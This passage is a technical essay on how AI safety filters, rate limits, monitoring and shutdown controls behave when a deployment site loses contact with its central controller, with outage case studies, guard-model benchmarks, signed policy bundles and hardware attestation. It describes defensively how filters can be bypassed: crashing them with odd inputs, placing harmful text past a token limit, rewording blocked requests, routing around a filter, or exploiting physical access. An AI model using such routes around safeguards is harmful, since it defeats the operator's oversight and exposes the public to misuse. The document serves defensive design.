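### One-way and partial failures

Blocking everything is the simplest test, but real failures are often partial. In OpenAI's rate-limiting failure of June 2026, most of the system could still communicate. Engineers should also block the remote services in the inventory one at a time. Most of these tests can be short if the engineers clear the relevant cache first.

The two directions also need separate tests. AWS documents the connections that a site's machines open to the control plane separately from those that the control plane opens to the machines. If a firewall blocks only the second kind, the kubelet can still send heartbeats and receive instructions over connections it opened. The site looks healthy, but staff at the centre can't read a pod's logs or open a command line in it. If a fault drops every packet sent to the site, ordinary connections fail in both directions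 because acknowledgements don't arrive. Logs may still reach the centre if the site sends them by a protocol that needs no acknowledgement. Staff could then watch a model misbehave but not send it a command. Amazon's network gateways count traffic in each direction separately, so an alarm on each count can help detect such a fault.

When the link is slow but still up, a remote filter that normally answers in 50 milliseconds might take ten seconds, and the gateway may then wait, refuse the request or skip the check. Engineers can find out which by adding delay and packet loss at the router. Failover that works when a region fails completely may also move too little traffic when the region fails only partly. On 19 July 2026, a regional copy of an identity database became unavailable, and OpenAI (2026) found that its automatic failover hadn't moved enough traffic away, so engineers had to redirect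 it by hand.

The number of disconnected machines can also affect whether pods are evicted. Suppose the example operator uses Amazon's managed Kubernetes service and labels each site as a zone. According to AWS, if four of a site's eight machines lose contact, the control plane evicts their pods because fewer than 55 per cent of the machines are unreachable. If five, six or seven lose contact, it cancels evictions. If all eight do, it evicts the pods because the other zones are healthy. In AWS's tests, one machine occasionally lost its pods even above the threshold, because the control plane had marked it for eviction before the others disconnected. An operator who tests only by disconnecting the whole site would see just one of these outcomes.

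## Choosing how each control behaves when cut off

Before engineers can test a disconnected site, someone has to decide how each control should behave when it can't reach its authority. A control fails open if it then allows everything, and fails closed if it refuses everything. In a power cut, for example, the lock on a fire exit should fail open, while the lock on a bank vault should fail closed. A control fails static if it keeps using the last settings it received.

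| Control | Fail open | Fail closed | Fail static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Replies go out unchecked | Every request gets an error | A local copy applies the last rules |
| Rate limits | Customers have no limit | Customers get no answers | The site applies the last limits it received |
| Monitoring | The model runs without logs | The model stops when logs can't leave the site | The site stores logs and applies the last alert rules |
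| Shutdown | The model runs until the link returns | The model stops when contact ends | The model runs until the link returns |

For shutdown, failing open and failing static both leave the model running, because the last instruction the site received was to run it. Failing static also requires a copy of the control stored at the site. If the safety filter runs only at the centre, the gateway has no old copy to use, and the operator must choose between sending unchecked replies and sending none.

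### A rule for choosing

One way to choose is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Refusing a harmless request loses its value, V. Answering without the check risks a harm of size H, and p is the chance that the missing check would have stopped that harm. The control should refuse when

p × H > V

No check catches everything, and harm that a check would have missed anyway is not a reason to refuse, so p is smaller than the chance that a request is harmful. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the filter stops 90 per cent of those, p is 0.00009.

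If a public text assistant at the example site averages 500 tokens per reply, it sends 100 replies a second, or 2.16 million in six hours. Suppose each reply is worth 2 cents to the user. The other figures below are also invented, with separate figures for minor misuse, such as scam emails, and for very rare requests for help with a serious attack.

| | Minor misuse | Severe misuse |
|---|---|---|
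| Share of requests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Share the filter stops | 90% | 90% |
| Average harm | $50 | $1 million |
| Expected harm per unchecked reply | 0.45 cents | 9 cents |

Minor misuse alone would justify failing open, since its expected harm is 0.45 cents per reply and each reply is worth 2 cents. Including severe misuse raises the expected harm to 9.45 cents per reply, so failing open is no longer justified. Over six hours, the expected harm is about $204,000, against $43,200 of value. The chance that even one severe request arrives during the outage is only about one in five, so most outages would end with no disaster, and the operator could easily conclude that failing open was safe.

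A stored copy of the filter changes the result again, because the site then loses only the extra protection the current filter provides over the old copy. If the copy misses 5 per cent of what the current filter would stop, the expected harm is about half a cent per reply, and the site should keep answering. The expected harm outweighs the benefit of answering only if the copy misses more than about 21 per cent.

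Now suppose the model is an agent that can transfer money, and the missing check is a fraud screen at the centre. Most customers can wait six hours for a transfer, so refusing one costs perhaps $1 in inconvenience. If one transfer in 2,000 is fraudulent, the average fraudulent transfer is $5,000, and the screen stops 80 per cent of them, then allowing a transfer without the screen adds $2 in expected harm. The site should therefore refuse the transfer or, better, hold it until the screen is available again. A chat user can't wait that long, so holding a reply is hardly different from refusing it.

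With the same figures, the operator should allow transfers below $2,500 if fraud stays at its normal rate. But criminals will probably attempt fraud more often once they learn that the screen is down. With a cap of $100 per customer for the whole outage, allowing transfers is still the better choice under the rule until about one in 80 is fraudulent, which is 25 times the normal rate. A low cap therefore gives the operator some protection if the fraud estimate is too low.

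Nobody knows the value of H for the worst uses of a language model, so the rule is more useful for finding break-even points than for giving exact answers. The calculation also has to include everyone's losses, because the operator earns money from each reply while strangers bear most of the harm from misuse. An operator that counts only its own losses will choose to fail open too often.

### Google's outage of 12 June 2025

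Google had to make this choice after 12 June 2025, when a malformed quota policy crashed the central service that authorises requests to Google Cloud. Ventrata, a company affected by the outage, reproduced Google's full incident report on its status page as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

Google's Service Control checks that each request is authorised and within its quota. It runs separately in each region and reads policies from a regional data store. On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check, releasing it one region at a time. The new code contained a fault, but the faulty part would run only after a particular policy change, so it never ran during the release.

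That policy change came at about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June. It contained blank fields, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle blanks, so Service Control repeatedly crashed and restarted worldwide, and API requests failed.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 minutes they had disabled the new check everywhere using a "red button" they had built. Full recovery took longer in some larger regions, up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one, because all the restarting copies of Service Control queried the data store at once and overloaded it. Google's public status page was down too, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. According to BTW Media's *One policy every region*, Google reported that the failure didn't directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources.

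Service Control failed closed in this outage because the crash left nothing to approve requests. Apparently nobody had chosen that behaviour. Google promised to divide the service into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails. It also promised to spread global data gradually, to leave time to detect a bad change.

Failing open suits a quota check fairly well. If the check is unavailable for three hours, some customers use more than their share, and Google can still bill them. Refusing requests instead can stop a hospital's booking system or a shop's payments. The extra load from failing open could overwhelm a busy region, but a simple local cap can prevent that.

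Google didn't specify in its promise which checks would fail open. Service Control checks authorisation as well as quotas, and letting a stranger read a company's files is much worse than letting the company exceed a quota. Service Control could also have failed static, rejecting the malformed policy and keeping the previous one, which had worked a minute earlier. A region that lost its connection at 10:44 would have kept the previous policy by accident, because the bad one couldn't have reached it.

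### Whether a safety filter should fail open

Google's remedy suits a safety filter much less well, because billing someone later can't undo the release of dangerous instructions. Attackers can also sometimes bypass the filter by crashing it with a strange input, if the gateway lets requests through when the filter fails.

An incident at Google shows how this could happen. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a configuration change on 27 February 2026 affected a safety filtering service that supports all Gemini models. For certain requests, the change activated code that eventually reduced the service's capacity. Customers got overload errors for almost two hours, until engineers reversed the change and added capacity.

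The filter in effect failed closed, although it's unclear from the report whether Google designed it to. If it had failed open, anyone who discovered which requests caused the trouble could have sent them to weaken the filter for everyone. But failing closed disrupted every Gemini model on that API, as well as Google's own customer-support agent. To avoid both outcomes, an operator needs a second filter that doesn't share the first one's faults.

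Failing open is reasonable for some models, such as one that only a few known employees use to search repair manuals. For that model, p and H are both tiny, and a mechanic may need the answer immediately.

### When the last known settings expire

Failing static works only while the stored information is accurate enough. Google's network lost contact with its controllers in July 2025, kept running on old information without trouble, and then failed when conditions changed.

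According to Google Cloud's *We are investigating elevated error rates with multiple products in us-east1* (2025), the incident began during a planned hardware replacement on 18 July. Workers had taken a redundant switch out of service, but someone then disconnected the active switch instead, which partitioned the network's control plane.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:06 am | Monitoring alerts engineers |
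| 7:39 am | Engineers identify the disconnected device and see no effect on customers |
| 7:50 am | The network's topology changes, and traffic starts taking poor routes |
| 8:40 am | Engineers restore Google Workspace by moving its traffic out of the region |
| 9:47 am | Technicians reconnect the device, and all services recover |

In the terms used here, the network was failing static, though Google describes it as "failing open". It kept forwarding traffic according to the last map it had received. For at least 44 minutes the map was still right and customers noticed nothing. Then the topology changed, and there was no control plane to update the map. Some links became congested and lost packets.

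The old settings became outdated at 7:50 because the facts behind them had changed, not because a timer had run out. A filter's settings likewise become outdated when someone publishes a prompt that gets past them, and so does a list of approved customers when staff revoke an account.

A disconnected site can't receive changes made elsewhere, so its stored rules and lists need time limits based on how often they change. If changes arrive at random at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that the site has missed at least one after t hours is 1 − e^(−rt). Suppose the operator updates its filter twice a week and revokes access for three customers a day. After six hours, the site has about a 7 per cent chance of having missed a filter update and a 53 per cent chance of having missed a revocation. If the operator accepts a 10 per cent chance for each, the filter rules expire after almost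 nine hours and the customer list after about 50 minutes.

This calculation is only a starting point because it assumes that changes are unrelated to the outage, which is false if someone cuts the link to use a new attack. It also treats every missed update as equally serious, but missing a revocation over an unpaid bill matters less than missing one for a customer who is building malware.

If a site's own logs show that conditions have changed, the site should end the old permission immediately, even if a nine-hour timer is still running. Such changes include a sudden rise in blocked requests, a restart that loads a different filter version, and a flood of unfamiliar users after a nearby site fails.

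The operator can also keep stored settings valid for longer by making fewer changes. After the July failure, Google paused non-critical workflows until it had added better safety controls. The operator of the example site could likewise postpone model upgrades and large traffic shifts during a partition, but it can't postpone revoking a dangerous customer's access.

### Stopping is also an action

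The rule so far covers only the value lost when a request is refused, but stopping can also cause harm. This happened on a large scale with driverless taxis during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

The power cut affected nearly a third of the city and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally request confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requested confirmation at once that it created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to congestion on already overcrowded streets. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

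Waiting for confirmation is a form of failing closed. It is sensible for one car at one confusing junction, and Waymo wrote that the procedure had worked in smaller outages. The large outage created the same problem across much of the city, so the requests came all at once. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets might require moving them in a particular order.

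Waymo eventually paused its service and told the fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to depots in waves. A parked car is much safer than one stopped in a traffic lane, though neither finishes its trip. Waymo also concluded that its original procedure was too cautious for a fleet of that size, and decided to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively.

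An AI operator could easily make the same mistake with human review. Suppose the example site normally sends one reply in 10,000 to a person for approval. That is 36 an hour, which one person can handle at a minute each. If the gateway becomes more cautious during a partition and sends one in 100, the site needs 60 people to review 3,600 replies an hour, and it can't reach any reviewers who work at the centre.

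Stopping an agent can cause harm, just as stopping a car in a traffic lane can. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records may have deleted them from the old system without adding them to the new one. Its designers should define a safe stopping point for each task, where the agent has either finished the current step or undone it. The site should refuse only if p × H is greater than the lost value plus the harm of stopping.

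US military policy has addressed this problem for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised person hadn't already selected. An aircraft that lost its link could keep flying, and the rule didn't prohibit it from attacking a target selected before the link failed.

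The rule therefore removed only one power. An AI agent could similarly complete transfers that a person had approved before the partition but start no new ones. Earlier approval can go out of date, though, for example if a target moves into a crowd or a customer cancels an order.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) replaced the 2012 version, and its policy section no longer contains the rule on lost communications. Under a broader requirement, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the limits of time and place its commander intended must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. If the link is down, the weapon may be unable to get that input and would then have to end the engagement. The directive's glossary lists communications problems among the causes of failure, but adds that minimising failure doesn't mean "never engaging targets", so the department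 doesn't treat inaction as the right fallback in every case.

These rules may have changed again. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary that revising it quickly would be risky, particularly if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on. A model that stops whenever it loses contact with its supplier would probably conflict with that requirement, so the military would have to hold the authority to renew the model's permission to run.

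### Dropping the most dangerous abilities first

A single setting for the whole model is too crude if the model can do both harmless and dangerous things. With staged fallback, the site turns off abilities one group at a time, starting with those where the expected harm from allowing them most exceeds the loss from refusing them. Suppose the model at the example site can chat, run code, send email and make payments.

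| Time since contact ended | The site drops | The site keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Deleting data, accepting new customers, and payments above a total of $100 per customer | Chat, code, email and small payments |
| 10 minutes | All payments, email to outsiders, and code that can use the network | Chat and code in an isolated environment |
| 50 minutes | All code, and chat for anyone except long-standing customers | Chat for long-standing customers |
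| 9 hours | Open-ended chat | Search of approved documents |

Many partitions end within minutes, as they did in the Californian network CENIC. The site can hold large payments immediately because a three-minute delay does almost no harm, but interrupting thousands of conversations for such a short failure would be wasteful. The 50-minute and nine-hour stages come from the earlier estimates for revocations and filter updates. In a six-hour outage, the site would reach the third stage and continue to serve its long-standing customers.

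Turning off risky tools, such as payments, may not be enough, because the model can still write harmful instructions in chat. The site may therefore also need to restrict subjects, for example by refusing detailed questions about pathogens or malware as soon as it loses contact with the central controller. This would inconvenience some legitimate researchers, but most of them can wait until the connection returns.

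Software outside the model has to enforce each stage. Even after the payment tool is removed from the list the model sees, an agent that is already running may still hold a password for the payment service. That service should refuse the password too, or the password should expire. Leases can automate this by giving each ability its own end time. Queued transfers also need a fresh check when the link returns, because otherwise a fraudulent transfer would only be delayed by six hours.

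More stages mean more combinations to test. Google's faulty quota code passed a region-by-region release because the code never ran during the rollout. Fallback code may run only once or twice a year, so its faults can go unnoticed in the same way. Three or four stages that engineers practise regularly are probably safer than a dozen they never practise. Each test should include an agent partway through a task, to confirm that the agent reaches a safe stopping point before it loses the ability it is using.

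## Running safety filters on the disconnected site

A site can apply its last filter rules during an outage only if the filter runs there. Most large models provide some protection even without a filter, because developers train them to refuse dangerous requests. That training is part of the weights, so it works wherever the model runs.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* why many operators don't rely on a model's built-in safety training alone. Updating it means retraining the model, which is expensive, and a user who gets past it faces no second check. Operators therefore add external filters, such as guard models. Copying a model's weights to a site doesn't copy these filters, so someone has to install them there too.

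Anthropic uses both kinds of protection for its Claude Fable 5 model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a separate classifier blocks a request, the system sends the request to a less capable model. A disconnected site with this design would have to keep the second model on its own disks or refuse the blocked requests.

Some filters work with only one model. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, combines an external classifier with a linear probe, a tiny classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. A probe trained on one model generally won't work on another, so a site that receives a new model needs a matching probe in the same delivery.

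Suppliers differ in whether they include safety filters with a model. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's on-premises version of Gemini comes with tools for detecting harmful content. Someone who downloads an open-weight model often gets only the weights.

### Where to put the filter

In many systems, the gateway calls the filter, waits for a verdict and then calls the model. If the filter has crashed, a setting in the gateway determines whether the request still goes through. In Cloudflare's gateway, customers can set each category of harm to "block" or "flag". If the filter doesn't respond, the gateway refuses the request when any category is set to "block", but lets it through unchecked when categories are set only to "flag". A customer who picks "flag" to avoid annoying users with false alarms has therefore also chosen to fail open, perhaps without realising it.

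A safer layout puts the filter program between the gateway and the model. The model accepts connections only from that program, which forwards a request only after the guard model returns a "safe" verdict. In Kubernetes, the operator can run both in one pod and have the model listen only on the pod's internal address. If the program crashes, requests fail because they have no other route to the model. At the example site, each of the eight machines could run its own filter, so one crash would reduce the site's capacity by an eighth. Batch jobs and engineers' test tools often have their own route to a model, and the operator has to close those routes too.

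Replies need the same treatment. Many guard models judge a reply only once it is complete, so the program must hold it back until then. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a faster kind of filter, which classifies each token as the model produces it so that the serving software can interrupt a bad answer. The program should release each token only after the filter has approved it, because if it sends every token until the filter flags a problem, a crashed filter looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

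A broken filter can also return "safe" for everything. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that score each of seven categories of harm and treat a result of all zeros as safe, so a fault that produces only zeros would let every request through. To catch this, the program can resend the always-blocked phrase from the disconnection test every few seconds and stop traffic if the phrase passes.

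For an agent, the program should check tool calls as well as text. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends putting a mediator with fixed rules outside the model. The mediator allows only listed actions, limits how often the agent can take them, and releases passwords only for approved actions. Its rules still apply if a disguised instruction gets past both the model's training and the guard model.

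### Microsoft's comparison of two local filters

Microsoft's *AI Guardrails Implementation in a Disconnected Environment* compares two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's open guard model, for sites without internet access.

| | Llama-Guard-3-1B | Llama-Guard-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| False positives (harmless requests blocked) | 0.61% | 0.2% |
| False negatives (harmful requests missed) | 19% | 38% |
| Median latency | 0.02 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
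| 99th-percentile latency | 0.04 seconds | 0.11 seconds |

Microsoft chose the 1B model. Surprisingly, the 8B model misses twice as many harmful requests. It also blocks fewer harmless ones, so it may have a higher threshold for blocking.

The test data are a good reason for caution. Microsoft used 416 rows from AgentHarm and a "golden dataset" for finding false negatives, but doesn't describe the golden dataset's size or contents. *AgentHarm*, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, was designed to test whether AI agents refuse malicious tasks, not whether filters detect them. Its 110 basic tasks are explicitly malicious, so it reveals little about requests that hide their purpose. Microsoft also left out a set of prompt-injection attacks and postponed tests in other languages.

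Microsoft also doesn't state the hardware or the number of harmless prompts. The false-positive rates could reflect only a few errors, since three false alarms among 490 prompts would round to one published rate and one false alarm would round to the other.

Cruz Filho and colleagues tested both models on 600 harmless English prompts, many chosen because they looked like violations. The 1B model wrongly blocked 11.5 per cent and the 8B model 4.8 per cent. The 1B model's rate is almost 19 times the one Microsoft found. Ordinary traffic contains fewer such prompts, so the true rate at a typical site is probably between the two. The 8B model missed about 26 per cent of harmful prompts in this test, rather than 38 per cent. An operator should therefore measure a filter on its own traffic before relying on either set of figures.

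Suppose a site receives 100,000 requests a day and 0.1 per cent are harmful, which makes 100 harmful requests and 99,900 harmless ones. Microsoft's rates give these daily results:

| | 1B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 81 | 62 |
| Harmful requests missed | 19 | 38 |
| False alarms | 609 | 200 |

With the 1B model, only about 12 per cent of blocked requests are harmful, so the site shouldn't suspend an account over a single block. During a six-hour outage, the model would miss about five harmful requests and block 152 harmless ones.

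The 1B model catches 19 more harmful requests a day but also produces about 410 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing a harmful request costs more than about 22 times as much as refusing a harmless one. With the earlier invented figures of $50 for minor misuse and 2 cents for a lost reply, the ratio is 2,500. The 1B model would still be the better choice with the much higher false-alarm rates from Cruz Filho and colleagues, which raise the break-even ratio to about 350.

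These figures are for a single attempt at each harmful request, but attackers can reword a blocked request and try again. If every new wording had an independent 19 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of five attempts would succeed 65 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks one wording will often block the next. Even without the central controller, the site can count blocked requests per account and slow down accounts that have many.

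### Smaller filters from 2025 and 2026

Several recent filters are smaller than the 1B model. Their developers usually report F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a filter catches most harmful text and most of what it flags is harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) lists average F1 scores of 84.7 on prompts and 78.8 on replies for the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen's streaming filter at its strict setting.

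*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports that LeanGuard, a filter with 395 million parameters, achieves an average F1 of 82.9 with about a hundredth of the computation of a filter that writes out its reasoning first. But with the threshold set to block only 1 per cent of harmless text, LeanGuard caught just 44.8 per cent of harmful text, while the reasoning filter caught 10.1 per cent. At that setting, LeanGuard would miss 55 harmful requests a day in the 100,000-request example and raise about 1,000 false alarms. That looks far worse than Microsoft's results for the 1B model, but much of the difference may come from the test data.

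Na's main result uses at most 512 tokens of input. If a site used that limit, an attacker could put the harmful part of a request after token 512, so the filter program would need to split longer prompts and check every piece.

*GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a family of compact filters. One takes 0.019 seconds per request, against 0.744 seconds for WildGuard, a filter with 7 billion parameters. The most accurate of them has an average F1 of 76.9. Larger filters still judge replies and multilingual text better.

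Cruz Filho and colleagues wanted filters that run on an ordinary processor without a GPU. They used the 8B Llama Guard to label about 97,000 prompts, then trained much smaller models to reproduce the labels.

| Filter | Parameters | Harmful prompts blocked | Tricky harmless prompts blocked | Median time without a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 0.024 seconds |
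| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 0.13 seconds |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | Typically seconds |

A site with 64 GPUs doesn't need a filter this small. At 100 requests a second and 0.02 seconds each, checking prompts would keep about two copies of the 1B model busy, and checking replies would need a few more. A filter that runs without a GPU is more useful as a backup, because a GPU fault won't stop it. The backup should come from a different model family, though, since small models trained on Llama Guard's labels have probably learned its mistakes and would often miss the same requests.

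### How quickly a filter becomes outdated

Ming and colleagues provide unusually detailed evidence on how often a filter needs updates for new attacks. Sangfor, the company whose product they studied, put a 1.7-billion-parameter filter into production on 30 March 2026. Over about two months, 15 new threats got past it and required updates, roughly one every four days. At that rate, a site disconnected for six hours has about a 6 per cent chance of missing an update, close to the 7 per cent estimated earlier for two updates a week. If the site is disconnected for a week, the chance is 83 per cent.

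The researchers measured the original filter and its successors on six of these threats:

| New threat | F1 of the original filter | F1 after the update for that threat |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 73 | 97 |
| False claims about territory | 22 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 99 |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 84 | 98 |
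| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58 | 97 |

The original filter caught 43 per cent of harmful gambling requests, and its replacement caught 99 per cent. On role-play, the original filter's main fault was that it blocked 67 per cent of harmless prompts. The updates changed its scores on six general safety tests much less. An outdated filter therefore still handles familiar attacks about as well as before but misses many new ones, and the harm during an outage depends mainly on how many users know what it misses.

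Sangfor's automated system took 16 to 24 hours to produce a new version, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. If someone discovers an attack just after the link breaks, a retrained filter won't be ready anywhere before a six-hour outage ends. During that time, the disconnected site would miss only updates already under way and quick measures such as blocking a phrase. A short outage is therefore less worrying than it first appears, unless an attacker times the cut to block an update.

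Anthropic's announcements suggest a slower pace for major changes. The company released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By 1 July it had retrained a cybersecurity classifier, which then blocked a newly reported bypass in over 99 per cent of cases. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. A site with the old filter would have kept diverting those requests, most of which were harmless.

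Providers may also make smaller changes without announcing them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" soon after its release. The system initially diverted the question to a weaker model, but within days it was answering the same question normally.

Malware detection provides a longer comparison, though only by analogy. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports testing a detector that was trained on three months of samples and then frozen. In the last two months of a 14-month dataset, it caught 96.2 per cent of malware, while a version retrained every month caught 99.5 per cent. The frozen detector's threshold was meant to hold false alarms at 0.1 per cent, but the rate reached 0.62 per cent in one month.

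### Signed policy bundles

The site needs a reliable way to tell how old its filter rules are. An operator can provide this with a signed policy bundle, a file that contains the rules, a version number and an expiry date. Here is a simplified example:

```
version:       418
issued:        5 December 2026, 08:00 UTC
expires:       5 December 2026, 17:00 UTC
guard model:   hash of the approved file
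thresholds:    weapons 0.2, fraud 0.5, self-harm 0.3
blocked text:  list 77
after expiry:  search of approved documents only
signature:     made with the operator's private key
```

Before it uses a bundle, the site checks the signature, the expiry time and the guard model's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The site holds a public key that can check the operator's signature but can't create one. It also checks that the version number is higher than any it has accepted before. Otherwise someone could reinstall an old bundle with a genuine signature and reopen a gap the operator had closed. If version 418 is faulty, the operator can send the rules from version 417 again as version 419.

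The site should store its highest version number in a security chip, because restoring an old copy of the disk could reset a number stored on the disk. It should also prevent its clock from going backwards, or an administrator could keep using an expired bundle by changing the date.

The centre has to reissue the bundle regularly, even when the rules haven't changed. If each bundle lasts nine hours and the centre issues a new one every hour, a site's bundle has between eight and nine hours left when an outage begins. If only the centre can sign bundles, staff also don't have to merge competing versions when the link returns.

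Because the signature protects the file on any route, a technician can bring an urgent update on a USB drive or download it through a mobile phone. Sending the rules separately from the guard model helps because a rules file may be only a few kilobytes. A guard model with 1.7 billion parameters is 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and would take about two and a half hours to send over a backup link of 3 megabits per second.

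A bundle with a valid signature can still contain bad rules. In June 2025, an authorised but malformed quota policy at Google brought down the service that read it. The site should therefore run a few dozen test prompts against each new bundle before switching to it, and keep using the previous one if the results are wrong.

### Withholding the model's key from an altered machine

An administrator at the site could leave the bundle untouched but remove the program that enforces it. Remote attestation can prevent some such changes. It depends on confidential computing, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes as running software in an isolated, hardware-protected area that shields code and data from the rest of the machine. The hardware can also sign a statement about exactly which software is running there.

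To use this, the operator stores the model's weights at the site only in encrypted form. A key service gives out the decryption key as follows:

1. The machine starts the protected area, and the hardware computes a hash of the software in it, including the filter program. That program then hashes the guard model and the policy bundle.
2. The protected area creates a new pair of keys. The private key never leaves it.
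3. The key service sends a random number. The hardware signs a statement containing that number, the hashes and the new public key.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved versions. The random number shows that the statement isn't a recording of an earlier one.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model's key with the new public key and sends it. Only the protected area can open it and decrypt the weights.

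A machine with an altered filter program produces a different hash, so it doesn't get the key. Existing systems use most of these steps. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol in which a developer verifies a protected machine and then encrypts a model to a key created inside that machine. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes hashing the model's weights once at startup, and an operator could do the same for the filter's weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud publishes a list of approved versions for its confidential AI service.

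The attested software has to include both the filter and its connection to the model, or an administrator could leave the approved filter running and send requests around it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, solved this with a wrapper program that contains the filter's code and handles everything that enters or leaves an agent. When they changed a line of the filter's code, verification detected the change in all ten trials. However, their guard model ran on an outside service, so a disconnected site would have to run it inside the protected area. The researchers also stress that proving a filter ran doesn't prove the answer is safe; the filter in their test caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content.

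On a protected machine without a GPU, their system took about 34 per cent longer to respond. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports a much smaller overhead on recent Nvidia GPUs, below 7 per cent for most language-model requests and close to zero for larger models.

If the key service is at the centre, a machine that restarts during the outage can't get its key, so its copy of the model stays down. Google Cloud sells a version of Gemini for customers' own buildings that has a stricter requirement. It runs in confidential virtual machines that must stay in contact with Google's attestation service. If they lose contact for more than 30 minutes, they shut down until it returns. In a six-hour outage, the model would be unavailable for about five and a half hours.

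The operator could instead put a small key service at the site, in a tamper-resistant device with its own list of approved versions. The model could then restart offline, but people at the site could physically reach the device. *EigenAI* (2026) describes reducing this risk by splitting a key among several services, so that a minimum number of them must approve a machine before it can rebuild the key in memory. Microsoft also recommends treating each key release as a renewable lease. The protected software must enforce the lease by erasing the key and the weights when it ends, because the key service can't take back a key it has already sent.

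### What physical access still allows

Attestation protects less well against someone who can open the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that designers built protected areas to resist attacks from other software, and that recent designs have given up some physical resistance for speed. Someone with enough skill and equipment might read or alter data as it moves between chips. *From Models to Services* also lists side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing, as a known limit.

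An administrator can also stop the model by cutting the power, or delay updates by cutting the network, and attestation can't prevent either. The administrator may be able to change software outside the protected area, such as the program that stores logs or carries out an agent's tool calls. Locked racks, tamper alarms and a rule that two people must be present make these changes harder, but an operator that doesn't trust the building's owner has little reason to rely on such protections.

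Withholding a key also helps only if the weights are secret. If the site runs an open-weight model, an administrator can download the same weights from another source and run them on the site's GPUs without a filter. Users or the operator could still detect that responses weren't coming from the approved system if they checked its attestation.

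## Enforcing rate limits without a shared counter

A safety filter evaluates each request by its text, so a copy at the disconnected site works as well as one at the centre until its rules go out of date. Rate limits are harder to enforce there because whether a customer may have another 1,000 tokens depends on how many that customer has already used at the other 19 sites, and the disconnected site can't get those counts.

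### What a limit protects

Limits that protect capacity are the easiest to enforce at a disconnected site, because the site's gateway can measure how busy the 64 GPUs are and hold each customer to a fraction of them without the central controller. Uber describes the purpose of these limits as preventing overload and cascading failures, in which one overloaded service causes the next to fail.

Costs are different because they add up across sites. Alauda's *Configuring Token Quotas*, a guide for companies that run their own AI gateway, gives examples such as a monthly token budget for each user of an expensive model or a cap on a whole department. GitLab's *Next Rate Limiting Architecture* uses the word "quota" only for global constraints of this kind. Failing open suited Google's quota checks fairly well because an operator can often bill for overspending later, though there may be nobody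 to bill if the key was stolen.

Misuse also adds up across sites, and charging for the extra usage later doesn't undo it. At 500 tokens per reply, 10 million tokens an hour is enough for 20,000 scam emails, while 500,000 tokens is enough for 1,000. Even 1,000 attempts an hour gives an attacker plenty of chances to reword a blocked request, so the site also needs to count blocked requests itself.

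### How separate counters multiply a limit

According to Uber, the most common way to enforce a limit across many machines is a shared counter, often in a fast database called Redis. Each request adds to the customer's total, and the system refuses requests once the total reaches the limit. This method has drawbacks even when the network is healthy. Cloudflare's *Build a rate limiter* warns that a single global counter slows down distant requests and limits total traffic to what the counter can handle.

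Suppose a partition splits the sites into k isolated groups, and each group keeps its own counter and applies the full limit L. Each group counts only its own traffic, so it allows up to L. The total can therefore reach

k × L

and a customer can get that much by sending L to every group.

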